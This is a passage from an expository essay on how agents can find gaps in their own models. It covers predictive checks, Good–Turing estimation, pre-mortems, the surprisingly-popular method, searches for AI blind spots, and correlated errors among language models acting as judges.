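The first premise is hard to deny, since even someone who only compares two numbers has to assume that they should match. But the second premise is false, because a check may rely on a part of the agent's model that the gap does not affect. If the shopkeeper compares the till's card payments with her bank statement when she does her taxes, she only has to assume that the two totals should agree to see that something is wrong, even if a software fault has never occurred to her.

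The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the eye's blind spot in the 1660s through his knowledge of anatomy, because his vision hid the gap from him. He had noticed in dissections that the optic nerve enters the eye to one side of the centre, so he arranged for an image to fall there to see what would happen.

Blind spots are hard to look for because the agent has no particular reason to run the check that would reveal the gap. Checks are therefore more useful if the agent runs them routinely, or for some other purpose, as the consultant did when he opened the bagel shop's records. A check can also reveal a gap without filling it. For example, the shopkeeper can tell from the bank statement that her records are wrong, but not why.

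### Comparing predictions with data

An agent can use its model to generate imaginary data and see whether they resemble the real data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a standard way to do this, called the *posterior predictive check*. A statistician fits a model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate many datasets, and chooses a feature to compare, such as the largest value or the slope of a line. If the simulations almost never match the real data on that feature, something is wrong with the model.

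Suppose the shopkeeper's till has come up short on 50 evenings in a row, and Bayesian updating has made her almost certain that the cause is theft by her clerk rather than miscounting. A predictive check simulates the evenings as if the clerk were stealing and compares the results with the data. If a thief leaves the till short on nine evenings in ten, only about one in 200 simulations of 50 evenings should have a shortage every evening (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Theft is therefore a poor explanation, even though it is better than miscounting, and she can discover this without having considered the software as a possible cause.

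Updating alone can't reveal that all of an agent's hypotheses are false. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, an ideal Bayesian reasoner is certain that the truth is somewhere in its hypothesis space, so it gives zero probability to the possibility that more data will lead it astray. The statistician who uses the model knows that the truth may not be there, and has to supervise the model from outside. Adding "none of the above" to the hypotheses would not remove the need for supervision, because someone would have to decide how probable the data were if none of the listed hypotheses were true. That choice could greatly change the credence in every listed hypothesis.

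Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on American voters. Gelman's team began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the model's predictions for each state against survey results, the two did not match. The difference between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another project, Gelman and a colleague assumed that redrawing electoral districts helped one party by a constant amount. A graph showed that redistricting mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one. In both projects, the researchers rejected the old model before they had a new one.

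A predictive check tests only the features that someone chooses to compare. If the shopkeeper had estimated the thief's habits from the same 50 evenings, she would have concluded that the thief steals every evening, and her model would have passed the check. To catch the mistake, she would have to compare something else, such as whether the shortfall is larger on days with more card payments. The software fault would produce that pattern, while theft and miscounting give no reason to expect it.

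Passing a check supports a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. Statisticians disagree about how often posterior predictive checks meet this standard, because these checks test a model against the same data it was fitted to. A wrong model can also pass because of what the agent does, as the overconfident manager's model did once she stopped varying her choices.

### Estimating the unseen from what has occurred once

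An agent that knows it may be missing something still has to decide how likely the missing thing is. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose a factory has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them had a cause that occurred only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is the number of causes seen once divided by the number of incidents:

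30 ÷ 200 = 15%

This works because we can take any one incident out of the record and treat it as the next to happen. Its cause would be new only if none of the other 199 incidents shared it. That is true of 30 of the 200 incidents, or 15%.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the chance of each cause stays the same. If the factory installs a new machine, the old record contains no information about how that machine might fail. When the assumptions hold, the estimate is fairly accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the number of observations, whatever the true chances are. For 200 incidents, the typical error is at most about 5.6 percentage points.

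The estimate is much less reliable for small samples. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three of the 15 answers occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. But if the model had answered Qatar twice and never Iraq, the estimate would have been only 7%.

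Vipulanandan and colleagues propose moving the estimated chance of seeing something new towards 50% when much of the evidence comes from things seen once. In simulations, the corrected estimates were about as good as the uncorrected ones. The correction helped most with small samples that contained many rare items.

A low estimate can be falsely reassuring. It doesn't distinguish one fairly common unseen cause from hundreds of rare ones, or measure how much harm they would do. If every recorded cause has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though an unseen disaster may still have a one in 10,000 chance of happening. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can avoid this kind of problem without assumptions about the source of the data. The absolute error shrinks as the sample grows, but it can remain large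 compared with the small probability being estimated.

The estimate also depends on how people sort what they see. If the factory's form offers a fixed menu of causes and workers put 25 of the 30 unusual incidents under familiar headings, only five causes appear once, and the estimate falls from 15% to 2.5%. The benefits office did something similar when it recorded harassment as "personal reasons". If the shopkeeper enters every shortage as "clerk", no cause appears just once and the estimate is zero, which implies that she has no causes left to discover. Sorting too finely causes the opposite error, since a record that treats every incident as unique gives an estimate of 100%.

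### Comparing oneself with other people

Other people can reveal a gap that an agent's own records don't show. The chemist John Dalton had long thought that people gave some colours the wrong names. In 1792, when he was about 26, he noticed that a pink geranium that looked sky-blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. He discovered that he was colour-blind when he asked his friends whether they saw the change and only his brother did.

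Dalton had missed the difference for so long because a colour-blind child can learn to call grass green and blood red, and so use mostly the same colour words as everyone else. Candlelight produced a colour change that he and his friends could describe and disagree about. Comparing what they saw did not reveal the cause, but he guessed that the fluid in his eyes was blue and asked for his eyes to be examined after his death. The examination showed that the fluid was clear. In 1995, researchers tested DNA from his preserved eye tissue and found that he had lacked the gene for one of the pigments needed for normal colour vision.

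In 1880, Francis Galton published a survey of mental imagery. He asked people to picture their breakfast table from that morning and say how bright, sharp and colourful the picture was. Many of the scientists he first asked replied that they saw nothing and had taken phrases such as "the mind's eye" for figures of speech. Galton compared them to colour-blind people who had not yet discovered their condition. He exaggerated how common this was among scientists. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated the survey with modern scientists in 2006, found none who lacked imagery altogether, and concluded that Galton's own data did not support his claim.

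In 2015, the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described 21 people who had never been able to form mental images, and named the condition *aphantasia*. Most had discovered in their teens or twenties, through a conversation or something they read, that they were unusual. A 2022 study by Lachlan Kay and colleagues found a physical difference, which suggests that people with aphantasia aren't just describing ordinary experience in different words. Most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine something bright, but the researchers found no such response in people with aphantasia as a group.

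Assuming that everyone else's mind works like one's own is a blind spot. It matters for someone like a teacher who tells pupils to memorise things by picturing them, because some pupils can't do this. Lacking mental images need not be a blind spot itself, since many people manage well without them.

Comparing views with other people cannot reveal a gap that everybody shares. Mariotte would not have discovered the blind spot at the optic nerve by asking his neighbours what they saw, because they had the same blind spot. Comparison also fails when people hide what they think, or when an observer cannot interpret the difference, as happened to many trapped learners who watched a better-informed partner.

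### Imagining that one has already failed

An agent can sometimes find a gap in its model by assuming that one exists. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended this to businesses in his 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem*. In a *pre-mortem*, held before work begins, the project leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person independently writes down possible reasons for the failure. The team then collects the reasons and changes the plan.

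In one of Klein's cases, a team was developing software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, someone who had been silent in earlier meetings said that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. Here the pre-mortem made it acceptable to raise a problem that a team member already knew about. A pre-mortem can also prompt people to think of things they had overlooked, but it cannot supply an idea that nobody on the team is able to conceive.

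The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to *The premortem*, a review of the research, a 1989 study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it as already past, but did not test whether the reasons were any good. Klein cited this study when he wrote that imagining an event this way makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues, 178 students evaluated a plan for a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

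In a 2016 experiment that gives more direct evidence, Gallop and Bischoff asked 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan was based on a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that did a pre-mortem were more likely to identify those problems than teams that brainstormed, and a panel of experts also judged more of their risks to be both creative and plausible. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop (2018) reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. The study used only about 20 teams and one plan, so the result needs to be replicated.

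Pre-mortems can also direct attention away from the agent's own faults. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer reported a pilot and three experiments in which 2,345 people in all predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they more often blamed things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A person who does a pre-mortem alone may therefore become less confident without learning anything about her own faults.

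In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict events from late 2025 using only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. They scored each forecast by its squared error, called a Brier score, so lower is better. On 1,367 questions, the forecaster owned by FutureSearch, the forecasting company behind the study, averaged 0.119, and the best agent built on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.130.

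The researchers then had another AI model rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in each written explanation. Asking why the forecast might be wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of explanations from the company's more accurate forecaster, but in only 4% to 10% of those from agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models. One question was whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would call a national strike of at least a week. The Claude agent took the union leader's threats at face value and gave a 72% chance. The company's forecaster considered how the strike might be avoided and gave 30%. No strike met the terms of the question, so the squared error was 0.52 for the Claude agent and 0.09 for the company's forecaster.

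This does not show that pre-mortems caused the better forecasts. FutureSearch designed its forecaster's explanations to list the strongest arguments on each side, so they were bound to discuss such arguments more often. The forecaster may also have gained from other methods that Liptay and colleagues list, such as averaging several forecasts and correcting for past errors. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* says that the company doesn't know whether the link is causal. In a later comparison, the company's forecaster still led the best single-model agent by 0.010, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). But the company keeps the system's design secret, so outsiders cannot test what the pre-mortems contribute.

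*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that tested the causal question directly by giving four models 100 questions, with and without an instruction to do a pre-mortem. The average Brier score was 0.008 better with the instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models are now old, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit of that size, which would be most of the lead that FutureSearch reported.

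### Recovering what a minority knows

Sometimes only a few members of a group know the right answer, and a majority vote would get it wrong. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such cases. Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

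Prelec and colleagues also ask each person to predict how others will answer. Those who say yes know of no reason to disagree, so they expect most people to say yes too. Those who know about Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. Suppose 60% say yes and predict on average that 80% of people will agree with them, while 40% say no and predict that 70% will say yes:

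| Answer | Share who give it | Average prediction of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 76% |
| No | 40% | 24% |

Suppose most people answer "yes" to a question, but more people answer "no" than the group expected. Prelec and colleagues call "no" the *surprisingly popular* answer and choose it over the majority's answer. They tested this method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

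The method works because people who know the right answer also know what mistake others are likely to make. Confidence alone would not identify them, since people who answer Philadelphia may be just as sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the right answer for ideal reasoners who share starting assumptions and differ only in their evidence.

Real people don't always fit those conditions. Suppose 10% of people believe a false rumour and correctly predict that 10% believe it. The other 90% have barely heard of it and predict 3%. The average prediction is then 3.7%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. An answer can also be surprisingly popular because people conceal it. Far more of the Saudi husbands supported women working than the husbands predicted, but this showed that they misjudged each other, not that they had special knowledge. The method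 also can only settle a question that someone has thought to ask. If the shopkeeper polled all her staff about whether the clerk is stealing, she might still not hear about the software.

### Searching a trained system for confident errors

Engineers can look for blind spots in an AI system by testing it from outside. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. It may learn to classify them by colour alone and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Checking only the pictures it labels with low confidence would miss this error.

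*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method for finding such errors without checking every picture. The method groups the pictures that the program labelled confidently by similar features. A person checks a few from each group, and the method then selects more from the groups where the person found mistakes. If white dogs form a group, finding a few mislabelled ones will lead the search to the rest. The regress argument does not apply here, because the person does not share the program's gap. But the method can find only errors in the available pictures, and it works best when similar errors fall into the same group.

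In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan and colleagues extended the idea to systems that act. Suppose a car learns to drive in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, it will treat an ambulance as an ordinary van and fail to give way. A person watching will approve of this behaviour when the vehicle is a van and object when it is an ambulance, but the two situations look the same to the car. The researchers' method uses this inconsistent feedback to identify where the system's description of the world is too coarse, so that the system can ask for help there. In tests on two simple games, direct corrections were generally informative, but demonstrations sometimes missed important errors because a person who acts well may never enter the situations in which the system would fail.

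In later research, the system does more of the search for blind spots itself. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that starts with an incomplete list of possible situations and adds each new one it reaches. It can't learn that a situation exists until it reaches it. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) searches more deliberately. It plays unfamiliar video games without being told the rules, the goal or what its actions do. It chooses some actions because its current model predicts they will succeed, which tests that prediction, and others because they may expose an error in its list of the kinds of things the game contains. An agent that explores in this way is less likely to fall into a learning trap, but testing a prediction in the real world can do damage that testing one in a game does not.

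### When the checkers share the gap

A second checker is useful only to the extent that it misses different things from the first. Suppose two proofreaders check the same book. The first finds 20 mistakes and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second caught half of what the first found, so she probably caught about half of all the mistakes, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. But if both were taught the same wrong rule about commas, they will miss the same comma mistakes, and the estimate will be too low.

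Developers increasingly use language models to check other models' work, but the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

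Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. Certain wrong answers look plausible to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are right will appear to share an error. Whatever the cause, a model that grades another against its own answers will mark their shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

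Asking more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The majority can outvote those who know the answer, as when most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The surprisingly popular method, which picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted, might recover some of the correct answers that the vote lost, but only if the models that were right could predict the others' mistakes.

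Choosing models that differ helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with similar groups that were not. When the groups used majority vote and answered the same number of questions, the diverse ones gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 15.4. There was no clear difference when four of five models had to agree.

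Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity helps so little. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. This depends on how often each model is wrong and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and the correlation is *r*, both accept a share of *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*):

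| False claims each model accepts | Correlation between their errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The two correlations above zero are averages from one of the study's methods for reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. The average was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents far fewer shared errors than halving each model's error rate, as the table shows. In the study, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another of the methods, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

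Second opinions can still be useful. In FutureSearch's test, the average forecast of four agents scored 0.125, better than any single agent. Their errors partly cancelled out, even though the agents probably shared many of them.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 such pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs, the contradictions expose 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and this check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

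Consistency is some evidence of accuracy. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that agents whose forecasts were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, so consistency can help rank forecasters before the outcomes are known. But training a model to answer consistently can weaken this check, because it removes the contradictions but may leave the errors that caused them.
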